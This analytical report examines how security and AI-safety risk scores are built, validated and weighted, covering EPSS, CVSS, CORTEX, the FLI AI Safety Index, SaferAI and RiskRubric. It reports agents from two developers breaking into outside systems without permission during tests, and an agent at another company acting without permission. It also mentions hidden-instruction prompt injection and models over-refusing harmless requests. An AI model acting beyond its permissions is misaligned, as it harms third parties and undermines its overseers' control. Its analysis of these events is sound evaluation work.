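The developers of EPSS tested it by measuring how many flaws a team would need to fix to catch a given share of those that attackers exploit. In *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more took 2,773 fixes and caught 62.7% of the exploited ones. EPSS caught the same share with 1,091 fixes. The third version did much better in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), where a team using CVSS had to fix 58.1% of all published flaws to catch 82.1% of the exploited ones, while a team using EPSS had to fix 7.3%. With about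 the same amount of work, EPSS caught 90.4% and CVSS caught 33.5%. Even so, about three in four of the EPSS fixes went to flaws with no recorded exploitation.

Developers who test their own score have many chances to choose a favourable comparison. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) made a separate comparison using a different outcome. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after the flaw was published, took the top 5% of flaws by each score, and counted how many of these the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days.

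| | Flaws from 17 March to December 2025 | Flaws from January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS, depending on ties | 3–9 | 1–5 |
| Caught by neither | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in the first period, so both scores carried some information and EPSS carried more. The result for early 2026 is inconclusive. CVSS scores have only one decimal place, and the researchers had to break ties by publication date because so many flaws scored 9.8. That rule selected 87% of the flaws on the CVSS list for 2025. Under another rule, CVSS could have caught fewer flaws than EPSS in early 2026. Only 11 of the more than 15,000 flaws entered the catalogue, which was too few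 to show which score was better. A test of company scores would have the same problem, with far fewer cases.

The result also depends on when someone reads the score and who assigned it. A week after one flaw was published on 19 December 2025, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an outside provider and an EPSS probability of 3.5%. Both scores put it in the top 5%. By day 30, the National Vulnerability Database had rated it 8.8, which moved it out of the CVSS top 5%, while its EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. It entered the catalogue in March. When Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded all CVSS scores from outside providers, CVSS caught one flaw in the first period and none in the second.

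EPSS's 40% in the first period is far below the 90.4% its developers reported, but the two tests measure different things. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws that were already in the catalogue on day 30, so their test covers only the slower cases. This excluded 92 flaws in the first period, more than twice as many as entered the catalogue later. With scores from day 7, EPSS caught 23 of 60 flaws and CVSS caught 14. The catalogue is also incomplete, since attackers may exploit a flaw without anyone noticing. FIRST began publishing a fifth version of EPSS in June 2026, after the last scores in this comparison, so these results apply to the fourth version.

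FIRST presents CVSS as a measure of severity, not risk, so a fair test would compare its scores with the damage done by flaws that attackers exploited. The studies above test it as a guide to what to fix first, which is how many companies use it. EPSS is not a full measure of risk either, because it does not estimate damage, and a flaw that attackers will almost certainly exploit may do little harm.

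CVSS's formula is public, so anyone can confirm that a score follows from the eight answers, but this has not made the score a good predictor. EPSS's model is private, but outsiders can test its predictions because FIRST archives every day's scores. Those who score AI companies could make their scores testable too, at almost no cost, by keeping every dated edition available along with the marks for each item.

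### AI security scores modelled on CVSS

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has adapted CVSS to AI agents. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) combines a CVSS score with factors such as how autonomously an agent acts and which tools it can use. These factors plausibly affect risk, since the same flaw can do more damage in an agent that can send emails and run code.

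AIVSS probably inherits the disagreement between raters. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent later reads, and raters must decide whether this attack is local or comes over the network. Almost the same question divided raters of the Acrobat flaw. Autonomy and tool use require further judgements, and people may find it harder to agree on how autonomous an agent is than on whether a user has to click on a link.

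The evidence that EPSS predicts exploitation does not show that an AI security score would do the same. EPSS was trained on thousands of flaws with a known history. An AI security score would need a similar record of which weaknesses attackers used, in which systems and when. This record would be harder to keep for AI, because a weakness in a model may work in one attempt out of twenty and may disappear or return when the developer updates the model. Until someone collects it, adding factors to an AI security score can make the score more detailed, but there will be no evidence that it makes the score more accurate.

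### A score built from recorded incidents

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, tried to base a score on what has already gone wrong. They started from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and sorted more than 1,200 incidents by hand into 29 kinds of weakness, such as leaks of personal data and discriminatory outcomes. Each kind receives a likelihood L from 0 to 5, based on how its number of incidents ranks among the others, and an impact I from 0 to 5, which depends largely on expert judgement. In the worked examples, these are combined as

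U = 1 − e^(−3LI/25),

which rises with L × I and levels off just below 1. The final score is 35% U and 65% five "modifiers", which describe the setting, including how vulnerable the users are, how strictly the law regulates the system and how much risk remains after safeguards. The researchers suggest values for the modifiers and set the default weights.

The incident data therefore have less influence than the description suggests. For a general-purpose public chatbot, the modifiers add 0.4375 to the score of every weakness. A weakness with a likelihood of zero scores 0.44, and one with the highest possible likelihood and impact scores 0.77. The band for "critical" risks starts at 0.85, so no weakness in such a chatbot could be rated critical, however many incidents were recorded.

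The counts also have problems. The incidents listed for the 29 kinds add up to 624, about half of the 1,200 that the researchers say they sorted. Under their stated rule, the seven kinds with the most incidents, a quarter of the total, should have a likelihood of 5, but only three kinds do. Readers can see these problems only because Muhammad and colleagues published their tables.

Reporting bias is harder to fix. The number of incidents in a database is the number that happened multiplied by the share that someone noticed, reported and entered. That share varies greatly between kinds of harm. The CORTEX table lists 66 incidents of toxic or false output and 12 of people copying a model by collecting its answers. Anyone can post a screenshot of an offensive answer, but copying a model can look like ordinary use, and the owner may never find out. If one in 20 cases of toxic or false output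 reached the database and one in 500 cases of copying did, the true numbers would be 1,320 and 6,000, and copying would be the more common harm.

The same bias affects comparisons between countries and industries. A consumer product failure in a country with an active technology press is more likely to enter the database than a failure inside a bank, or one reported only in a language the database's editors do not read. The bias is a particular problem for lack of monitoring, which has 12 recorded incidents and the second-lowest likelihood, because organisations that do not monitor their systems are the least likely to notice failures.

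Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge underreporting and bias by region and sector. They argue that adding two sources, MIT's incident tracker and the OECD's monitor of AI hazards, reduces the bias. This should help where those sources cover cases that the database misses, but if they also depend on public reports, they will miss many of the same cases.

The researchers check the scores by simulation, varying L and I by up to 10% and the modifiers by small amounts. They recompute each score 1,000 times, and it usually changes by only 0.01 or 0.02. This shows that small errors in the inputs cause small errors in the score. But the two reporting rates in the invented example above differ by a factor of 25, far more than the simulation covers.

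A better check would be to compute the scores from incidents up to a certain date and see whether they predict later incidents. Even a good result would be hard to interpret if the later incidents came from the same database, because journalists will probably overreport the same harms next year as this year, so the scores might be predicting news coverage. EPSS has a milder form of this problem, since it is trained only on detected attacks.

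### The summer of 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 index on 3 June. Anthropic ranked first overall, and OpenAI ranked first in Risk Assessment with the same C+ as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Later that summer, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems without permission during security tests. Anthropic's earliest case was in April, before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

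Anyone using the index to guess which companies' agents would do this would probably have started with the lowest-ranked companies. This is an informal test, because nobody stated a prediction in advance. For Anthropic, it is also only partly a test of prediction, because some of the breaches had already happened when the panel assigned its grades. Those cases test whether the index could detect an existing problem, which it had little chance of doing from public information and a voluntary survey.

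The two companies that disclosed breaches were the top two of the nine ranked. If rank had nothing to do with which companies disclosed breaches, the chance of this would be 1 in 36. Taken at face value, the result suggests that better grades go with more breaches, so the score may have failed as a measure of danger. However, two companies in one summer are very little data, and it is always possible to find a striking pattern after the event. There are also good reasons to expect this pattern even if the index is a sound measure of how well companies manage risk.

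The leading developers run more agents, and their agents are better at breaking into computer systems. A company that runs a hundred times as many agents as a competitor, with a tenth of the failure rate per run, would still have ten times as many incidents. The breaches also happened during the kind of testing that the index rewards. Its Risk Assessment domain gives credit for testing models for dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, and the Future of Life Institute gave an F to four companies that offered little or nothing to assess. A company that never tests whether its agents can attack other computers cannot have an accident during such a test, but its customers may discover the capability instead.

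Disclosure could also explain some of the difference. Anthropic has the highest grade for Information Sharing, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind share second place. If a less open company had a similar breach, the public might never hear of it. The index's reviewers faced this problem when they graded whistleblower protection at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation, which may mean only that nobody spoke up. But disclosure probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the victim of a breach can report it even if the developer stays silent. The index also records an incident at a lower-ranked company, Alibaba, where an agent acted without permission. Reviewers credited the company with handling it properly.

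The index may also measure something other than danger, since its grades mostly concern practices and openness. The grades were also not high in absolute terms. Even Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+ for Existential Safety, which includes the control of models inside the company. Readers who took the index to mean that no company adequately controlled its systems would have been less surprised by the summer's events than those who looked only at the ranking.

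The reviewers' comments were more informative than the letter grades. The reviewers warned that companies were paying too little attention to the risks of using new models internally before release, a warning that is lost when six domains are averaged into one grade. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers did not predict these breaches, but they drew attention to what models do before the public can use them.

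The most likely explanations seem to be greater exposure and the difference between how dangerous a company's systems are and how well it manages risk, with disclosure adding to the effect. The breaches are therefore strong evidence against using the ranking to decide whose systems are safest, but weak evidence about whether Anthropic and OpenAI manage risk better than the others. To settle whether they do, outsiders would need the number of agent runs at each of the nine companies and a count of breaches under the same reporting rules. The number of runs matters because two breaches in ten thousand runs is a hundred times the rate of two in a million.

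The institute can include the summer's breaches in its next edition, which already has an indicator for major safety incidents. That would be reasonable, since a grade should reflect what a company has done. But the breaches would then help determine the new grades, so they could not also be used to test them. Only incidents after an edition's closing date can test that edition, and the institute would need to say beforehand which incidents will count.

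## How designers' weights shape the result

Nobody yet has good records of which practices prevent harm at AI companies, so designers cannot derive a score's weights from such records and instead decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. In the weighted sum S = Σ wᵢxᵢ, each mark xᵢ is multiplied by its weight wᵢ. A designer's opinion about what matters can therefore affect a company's rank as much as the evidence about the company does. If the scorer publishes the marks, anyone can calculate how large this effect is.

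### Weights inside weights

Scorers usually arrange indicators in levels. Each indicator has a weight within its group, and each group has a weight within a larger group. An indicator's share of the total is the product of these weights. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 grading sheet on risk identification, which uses SaferAI's criteria, has up to four levels.

| Criterion | Weights multiplied | Share of the total |
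|---|---|---|
| Covers the risks known from the literature | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
| Publishes risk models for every risk it identifies | 25% × 40% × 40% | 4% |
| Defines its risk modelling method precisely | 25% × 40% × 40% × 70% | 2.8% |
| Has staff with the expertise to find unknown hazards | 25% × 20% × 70% × 30% | about 1% |
| Uses outsiders with the expertise to find hazards | 25% × 20% × 30% × 33% | 0.5% |

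The first criterion counts ten times as much as the last. OpenAI's mark of 10% for staff expertise added 0.1 percentage points to its total, and a perfect mark would have added only 1 point. The five criteria on unknown hazards together carry 5% of the total (25% × 20%), the same as the single criterion on risks from the literature. Someone who expects the worst harm to come from a danger nobody has listed would want a very different split.

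Weights at the middle levels can decide which company leads. In the same sheet, Meta came first in risk identification with 33%, ahead of Anthropic with 28%. Meta scored much lower on covering known risks (13% against 30%) but much higher on risk modelling (69% against 41%), and each group had a weight of 40%. Anthropic would lead if risk modelling had a weight below about 31%, with the difference going to known risks.

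### First place in the SaferAI study

In the results of Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is the average of four larger differences that mostly cancel out.

| Heading | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead | Weight at which OpenAI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | −6 | above 36% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | −7 | above 34% |
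| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | +3 | none |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | +14 | below 19% |

The last column changes one weight at a time and lets the other three headings share the rest equally. If governance has weight g, for example, Anthropic's overall lead is

L = 14g + (1 − g)(3 − 6 − 7)/3 = 14g − (10/3)(1 − g).

At the study's weight of 25%, L is exactly 1 point. It falls to zero at g = 10/52, or about 19%, and OpenAI leads at lower weights. Because the researchers round the published marks for the headings to whole percentages, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 13% to 25%.

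A designer could also change several weights at once. If every combination of four weights were equally likely, Anthropic would rank above OpenAI only about 57% of the time.

Designers could reasonably disagree about whether governance should count for 15% or 25% of a score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that are still being developed. A designer might therefore give governance less weight, because a high mark takes less original work. But they also argue that strong governance helps prevent competition from gradually weakening safety practices. If so, governance deserves more weight, since a company's other promises may depend on it.

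OpenAI's place near the top is much more secure than Anthropic's lead over it. OpenAI scores higher than nine of the other eleven companies under all four headings, so it would stay ahead of those nine however the headings were weighted. G42 scores higher than OpenAI only on governance, by 38% to 35%, and governance would need more than 81% of the weight for G42 to overtake it overall.

### The order in the AI Safety Index

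The same test is harder to run on the AI Safety Index because the Future of Life Institute publishes each company's total to two decimal places but its six domain grades only as rounded letters. Converting Anthropic's letters to grade points and averaging them gives 2.55, while its published total is 2.66. The averages for the other eight companies are also below their published totals, by 0.06 to 0.31 points, which would be consistent with the institute rounding domain grades down.

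If scores are based on the letter grades, no choice of domain weights can reverse the order of the top three, because Anthropic's grades are at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's are at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Changing the weights can at most produce a tie, for instance if all the weight went to Risk Assessment, where all three have a C+.

Anthropic's overall lead is slightly less certain with unrounded grades. The institute's report states that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, so OpenAI's unrounded C+ must be slightly higher than Anthropic's. But two grades that round down to a C+ can differ by at most 0.4 points. Even with a lead that large, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic overall only if Risk Assessment had about 57% of the weight.

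Fourth place is less secure. Meta has higher letters than Alibaba Cloud in four domains and ties with it in Existential Safety, where both fail. In Current Harms, however, Alibaba Cloud has a C- (1.7) and Meta a D- (0.7). If Current Harms has weight c and the other domains share the rest equally, Meta's lead is

L = −1.0c + 0.64(1 − c),

where 0.64 is its average lead in the other five domains. Alibaba Cloud moves into fourth place once c exceeds about 39%. The published totals imply a threshold somewhere between 38% and 49%, depending on how much the letters hide. This is more than twice the current weight of one-sixth, but a buyer who cares mostly about how models behave today might well choose it.

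Giving all 37 indicators the same weight, which readers may think fairer, would make Information Sharing 27% of the total and Current Harms 24%, while Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance & Accountability would be 11% each. The order of the nine companies based on their letter grades would not change.

The middle of the ranking was much more fragile in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard for that edition put xAI fourth with 1.17 and Alibaba Cloud eighth and last with 0.98. Alibaba Cloud would have placed fourth if its grade in a single domain had been slightly more than one full letter higher. The December totals also confirm that OpenAI lost its C+ when its score fell by only 0.03 points, from 2.31 to 2.28.

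### Assigned and effective weight

The weights discussed so far are assigned weights. An indicator's effective weight is how much it moves the totals or ranks. The two differ because an indicator can separate companies only if their marks on it differ. If every company got the same mark for whistleblowing policy, the ranking would depend entirely on the other indicators, even if whistleblowing policy had half the assigned weight.

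Suppose that a score averages two uncorrelated indicators with equal weights. Companies' marks on the first have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their marks on the second have a standard deviation of 5. The variance of the total, a measure of how widely the companies' totals are spread, is then

0.5² × 20² + 0.5² × 5² = 100 + 6.25 = 106.25.

The first indicator accounts for 100/106.25 of this, or 94%. To give the two equal influence, a designer would need to weight them 20% and 80%.

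Real indicators are usually correlated, and then each one's share also includes the part of the spread that it has in common with the others. One way to calculate the share is

effective weight of i = wᵢ × Cov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S),

where Cov is covariance, which is high when companies with good marks on i also have high totals, and Var is variance. The shares add up to one. Applied to the published marks and letters, the formula shows that equal weights have unequal effects in both company scores.

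| Score and part | Assigned weight | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI study: risk identification | 25% | 20% |
| SaferAI study: risk analysis and evaluation | 25% | 17% |
| SaferAI study: risk treatment | 25% | 31% |
| SaferAI study: risk governance | 25% | 31% |
| AI Safety Index: Risk Assessment | 17% | 19% |
| AI Safety Index: Current Harms | 17% | 15% |
| AI Safety Index: Safety Frameworks | 17% | 18% |
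| AI Safety Index: Existential Safety | 17% | 11% |
| AI Safety Index: Governance & Accountability | 17% | 20% |
| AI Safety Index: Information Sharing | 17% | 19% |

(Because of rounding, the shares do not add up to exactly 100%.)

In the SaferAI study, governance and treatment have nearly twice the influence of risk analysis, because all twelve companies have similarly low marks for analysis. In the AI Safety Index, Existential Safety has the least influence of the six domains, about half that of governance. Six of the nine companies have an F in it, so it barely separates them. But it lowers every company's total, which makes the institute's verdict on the industry a good deal harsher. Without it, Anthropic's average grade would rise from 2.55 to 2.8 and Meta's from 1.05 to 1.26.

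A domain that nearly every company fails can't do much to distinguish them, so its small influence on the ranking isn't necessarily a flaw. The problem is that a reader who sees six equally weighted domains will probably assume they contribute equally to the ranking. Effective weights also depend on which companies the scorer includes. If three companies with excellent plans for extreme risks joined the index, Existential Safety would gain influence even though its assigned weight would still be one-sixth.

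### Indicators that reflect the designer's own views

Leaving something out of a score gives it a weight of zero, and adding an indicator reduces the weight of the others. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute added two indicators to its Current Harms domain, increasing the number from seven to nine. If a reviewer weights the indicators equally, each of the original seven counts for 11% of the domain, down from 14%.

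Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern the institute itself. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether the company endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The indicator's definition describes an open letter endorsed by a broad coalition and does not mention the institute's role.

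There is a case for both indicators, because answering questions about safety is a form of openness and leaders who publicly call for restraint may find it harder to act recklessly later. But a company that manages its risks well would still lose credit for disagreeing with the scorer about whether a ban is good policy. Of the nine companies' chief executives, only Z.ai's signed the statement. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI also signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

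The reviewers set their own weights within a domain, so nobody outside the panel knows how much these two indicators count. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, each would carry one-sixtieth of a company's total. xAI, which did not answer the survey, is 0.05 short of a passing grade. Going from an F to an A on the survey indicator would add 4/60, or about 0.07, and raise its overall F to a D-. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, which corresponds to 0.6 grade points on one such indicator. The two indicators could easily account for that difference, because Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither.

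### Scaling and missing evidence

Before adding marks together, a designer has to decide how many points each mark is worth. On the scale that Stelling and colleagues use, "barely acknowledged" earns 10%, "partially addressed" 25% and "moderately addressed" 50%. They made the steps smaller at the ends of the scale because they think telling absence from minimal presence takes more precision than telling middling marks apart. This spacing also lowers the scores of weak frameworks. If the seven marks were evenly spaced, a 10% would become about 17% and a 25% about 33%.

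Readers can check this on the July 2025 risk identification sheet, which uses marks from the same scale. With even spacing, Anthropic would go from 28% to 31% and Google DeepMind from 17% to 21%, while Meta, which has more high marks, would stay at 33%. The five companies would keep the same order, but Meta's lead over Anthropic would shrink from about four points to two.

A designer can also measure companies or models against each other instead of against a fixed standard. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a good grade means that a model poses no more risk than a reference group of current models. If the reference models improved, a model could get a worse grade for the same answers. The AI Safety Index uses absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could fail or all could get an A.

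The treatment of missing evidence also affects scores. SaferAI gives 0% to a criterion that a framework does not mention. If it left such criteria out instead, their weight would shift to the criteria the company did address, so each company would in effect have its own set of weights. In the AI Safety Index, for example, leaving out Alibaba Cloud's F for Risk Assessment would raise the average of its letter grades from 0.68 to 0.82. Leaving out unaddressed criteria rewards companies for staying silent about their weaknesses, which is a good reason for SaferAI's stricter rule. However, that rule treats an undocumented practice the same as an absent one.

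### Whether strengths can offset weaknesses

A weighted average lets a company offset a bad mark for one practice with a good mark for another. This makes sense when one practice can substitute for the other. In the SaferAI study, for example, a company that does not test its models thoroughly itself can still get full marks if it has outsiders do so. Offsetting makes less sense when both practices are needed. For example, even excellent rules about who may stop a release are of little use if the company never looks for reasons to stop one.

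One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies n marks and takes the nth root, so a low mark lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. With the four headings of the SaferAI study still equally weighted, the geometric mean is 33.0% for OpenAI and 32.4% for Anthropic. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic for first place because its marks are more even. Ranking the companies by their lowest mark under any heading also puts OpenAI first, with 28% against Anthropic's 21%, and drops xAI from joint eighth to joint last because of its 5% for risk treatment.

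A stricter averaging rule can also hide differences between companies. Six companies in the AI Safety Index have at least one F, which is worth zero grade points. If the institute took the geometric mean of the grade points, all six would score zero overall, and readers could no longer use the overall score to distinguish Meta from Mistral.

Designers of model scores face the same choice with refusals. A model that refuses every request is safe against misuse but useless. Artificial Analysis's December 2026 Safety Index therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. It uses what it calls a refusal-weighted mean, which gives refusals more weight because the harms covered are so serious. Three invented models show how much the result depends on the size of that extra weight and on the kind of mean.

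| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Equal average | Average with 75% on refusals | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50 | 75 | 0 |
| Cautious | 98% | 60% | 79 | 88.5 | 74 |
| Helpful | 80% | 98% | 89 | 84.5 | 88 |

The helpful model answers ten times as many harmful requests as the cautious one, yet it scores higher unless refusals get more than about 68% of the weight. The last column shows the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b) for two rates a and b, which, like the geometric mean, falls below the simple average when the rates differ. HiveTrace uses it to rate filters that separate harmful content from safe content, so that a filter cannot score well by blocking everything.

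A scorer can also report the two rates separately. Artificial Analysis includes an evaluation called FORTRESS-AA, whose name suggests a link to Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark. *Fortress* ranks models by how readily they produce harmful content and shows in brackets how often they refuse harmless requests. A model that refused everything would probably rank first, but readers could see from the number in brackets that it was useless. Users could then choose a model according to which kind of error matters more to them.

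Decisions about what to test also have a large effect. Artificial Analysis leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, because it depends heavily on context. All of these have zero weight for now, though the company intends to expand into such areas. It also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs downloadable models on its own machines without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers. This is realistic for someone determined to do harm, who would not install the filters. But it may make a downloadable model look more dangerous than it would be in a hospital that did install them.

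### RiskRubric's new weights

Most scorers eventually revise their weights. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced new weights for the Cloud Security Alliance's RiskRubric, which gives AI models a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade.

| Pillar | New weight | Weight since September 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive Agency | 16% | – | +16 |
| Safety | 16% | 15% | +1 |
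| Transparency | 16% | 15% | +1 |
| Privacy | 16% | 20% | −4 |
| Reliability | 16% | 20% | −4 |
| Security | 20% | 25% | −5 |
| Reputation | 0% | 5% | −5 |

The largest change is the new Excessive Agency pillar, which measures whether a system stays within its permitted scope. It replaces Reputation, which Catteddu says mixed up a vendor's track record with the behaviour of its model. Both decisions are easy to defend. The alliance designed the new version to cover AI agents as well as models, and an agent that exceeds its instructions can do damage that a chatbot cannot. Catteddu gives no specific reason for reducing Security from 25% to 20% or Reliability from 20% to 16%.

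In total, 18% of the weight moves from some pillars to others, so a model could gain or lose up to 18 points without changing at all. In a more ordinary case, a model with 80 on every old pillar and 40 on Excessive Agency would drop from 80 to 73.6. Anyone who follows scores over time would need them calculated under both the old and new formulas to know whether a model had become worse or the formula had become stricter.

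The alliance also plans to adjust the scoring to the type of system, because models, agents and the servers that connect them to tools have different risks. This should make each score more relevant, but a 75 for an agent and a 75 for a model may then mean different things. A separate confidence index will show how many testing tools contributed to a score, which helps readers judge how much evidence there is but not whether the weights are right.

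### Can a designer reach any result?

Critics of composite scores object that every free choice gives a designer another way to get the answer they want. A score with 65 criteria has 64 weights that can vary independently, as well as choices about scales, missing evidence and averaging. An honest designer might try a few versions and discard one because it puts an obviously careless company near the top, believing that this corrects a mistake. But they are using their existing opinion of the companies to choose the formula, so the score cannot serve as independent evidence for that opinion.

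The SaferAI study shows that the objection is at least partly right. A designer who preferred OpenAI to Anthropic could lower the weight on governance to 15%, raise the weight on risk analysis to 35% or switch to a geometric mean, and could give a respectable reason for each change.

Changing the weights can reorder only some companies. One company dominates another if its marks are at least as good on every part of the score and better on at least one. No set of weights can then put the dominated company ahead, unless some weights are negative, which would penalise good practice. One company dominates the other in 31 of the 36 possible pairs on the AI Safety Index's letter grades, and in 33 of 66 pairs under the SaferAI study's four headings. A hostile critic could therefore change the weights to reorder a large part of SaferAI's table but very little of the AI Safety Index's.

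Rounding weakens this protection slightly. Alibaba Cloud dominates Z.ai on letter grades, yet Z.ai has the higher published total. The protection also weakens when a designer can change weights at a finer level. OpenAI dominates Meta across SaferAI's four headings, but Meta has 41% for risk modelling and OpenAI no more than 29%. A designer could put Meta ahead by giving nearly all the weight to risk modelling, but that is only one part of one heading, so the result would hardly be a score for a whole framework.

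Dominance also does not show that the marks are correct. If reviewers' general impressions of a company affect all its grades, its rank will stay the same whatever the weights. The AI Safety Index's ranking may be robust partly for this reason.

Having to give reasons in public also limits designers. Stelling and colleagues publish their weights and say they keep their method fixed over time, which would prevent them from adjusting the weights to suit the next set of companies. The institute's reviewers give written reasons for their grades but not their individual weights, so an outsider cannot check whether a reviewer applied the same priorities to Anthropic as to xAI.

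When designers publish reasons for their weights, readers can rule out extreme weights more easily than they can settle close calls. G42 would rank ahead of OpenAI only if governance had more than 81% of the weight, which nobody could plausibly defend. But there are decent arguments for giving governance either 15% or 25%, and the order of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on which the designer finds more convincing. SaferAI's marks support the claim that these two companies have the strongest frameworks under most reasonable weights, but they do not show which is better.

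## Alternatives to weights chosen by the designer

A designer who cannot justify giving governance 25% of a score instead of 15% can ask other people to set the weights or use a formula to calculate them. The main reference on these methods is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers scores that combine several indicators, mostly country rankings on subjects such as innovation. AI risk scores also combine several indicators, so the methods apply to them too. The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them.

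Three invented AI companies will serve as a test case. Their marks are out of 100.

| Company | Testing | Governance | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| Brightwell | 30 | 80 | 85 |
| Calder | 90 | 40 | 35 |

### Equal weights

With equal weights, Brightwell comes first with 65, followed by Ashdown with 60 and Calder with 55. According to the OECD handbook, most composite indicators use equal weights, which can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis for the weighting. The weights in a weighted average determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, one more point for openness makes up for one point less for testing, so Brightwell can lead despite testing so little.

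The designer still decides what counts as one indicator. Suppose the designer splits testing into tests for dangerous capabilities and tests of safeguards, and each company gets the same mark for both. Testing now makes up two of the four equally weighted indicators, so it accounts for half the total. Calder moves from last place to first, even though nobody has changed a mark or openly favoured testing.

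### Expert panels

In a budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators and the scorer averages the allocations. Suppose three experts divide their points between testing, governance and openness as 70/20/10, 50/20/30 and 30/35/35. The average is 50/25/25, which gives Calder 63.75, Ashdown 60 and Brightwell 56.25. This reverses the order under equal weights. Without the first expert, the weights would be 40/27.5/32.5 and Brightwell would lead again. Whoever appoints the panel therefore strongly influences the result.

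The OECD handbook recommends experts with a wide range of knowledge who specialise in the whole subject rather than in one indicator. A biodiversity index, for example, needs biodiversity experts, not ornithologists. For the broadest choices, such as how to weigh the economy against the environment, the handbook treats ordinary voters as the experts. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever they think governments are neglecting rather than to what matters most.

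Budget allocation works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people struggle to divide points among more. SaferAI's 65 criteria are far too many, but its four headings would be manageable. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers already decide what to emphasise within each domain, so writing this down as points would be a small extra task for them.

Pairwise comparison, also called the analytic hierarchy process, asks experts which of two indicators is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. If an expert considers testing twice as important as either governance or openness, and those two equally important, the weights are 50%, 25% and 25%. Q indicators form Q(Q − 1)/2 pairs, so the AI Safety Index would need 15 comparisons for its six domains but 666 for its 37 indicators.

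Many of these comparisons are redundant, so the scorer can detect contradictions, such as an expert ranking testing above governance, governance above openness, and openness above testing. But an expert can be consistent and still be wrong about what prevents harm.

### Weights from principal components

Principal components analysis derives weights from the marks by finding the combination of indicators that captures the most variation between companies. Each indicator's loading is its correlation with that combination. The OECD handbook's method squares the loadings and scales them to get weights. These weights correct for overlap between indicators and do not measure importance. If the indicators are uncorrelated, the method cannot produce weights.

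In the invented example, one component captures about 99% of the variation. It contrasts companies that test a lot with companies that are open and well governed, so the loading for testing has the opposite sign to the other two. If the loadings were used directly as weights, either good testing or good openness and governance would lower a company's score. Squaring the loadings removes the signs and gives weights of 34/33/33, which put Brightwell first again.

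Three companies are far too few for a serious analysis, but larger samples can have the same problem. In the handbook's example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, technology exports have a loading of −0.64 on the first component. The analyst also has to choose how many components to keep and how to extract them. The university indicator in that index gets 16% of the weight under one extraction method and 2% under another.

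### The weights most favourable to each company

Data envelopment analysis lets each company use the weights that make it look best. When scorers use it to build an index, they call it the "benefit of the doubt" approach. A company's score is its weighted total divided by the highest total that any company gets with the same weights:

score of c = max over w of (Σ wᵢxᵢ for company c) / (highest Σ wᵢxᵢ among all companies).

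Brightwell puts all its weight on openness, and Calder puts all of its on testing. Ashdown doesn't lead on any indicator, but with weights of 40/60/0 it gets 63 and the other two get 60. Each company ranks first under its own weights, so all three get a perfect score of 1.

Companies cannot complain about the weights, since any other weights would give them the same score or a lower one. But ties are common. In the OECD handbook's example, Finland, the United States and Sweden all score 1. Designers can limit how far companies may shift the weights, but those limits then affect the scores. If each indicator must carry at least 30%, Brightwell still scores 1, while Ashdown falls to 0.98 and Calder to 0.95.

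This approach is a poor choice for a headline risk score, because a company could give its most dangerous weakness a weight of zero. It is more useful for supporting a criticism, because a company that scores badly even with the weights it would have picked for itself cannot blame the weights.

### Weights fitted to outcomes

A scorer with records of past harm can choose the weights that would have best predicted that harm, as FIRST does with EPSS for software flaws. This replaces opinions about which practices matter with evidence, but someone still has to choose which outcome to predict, and weights that predict data breaches may be useless for predicting deaths.

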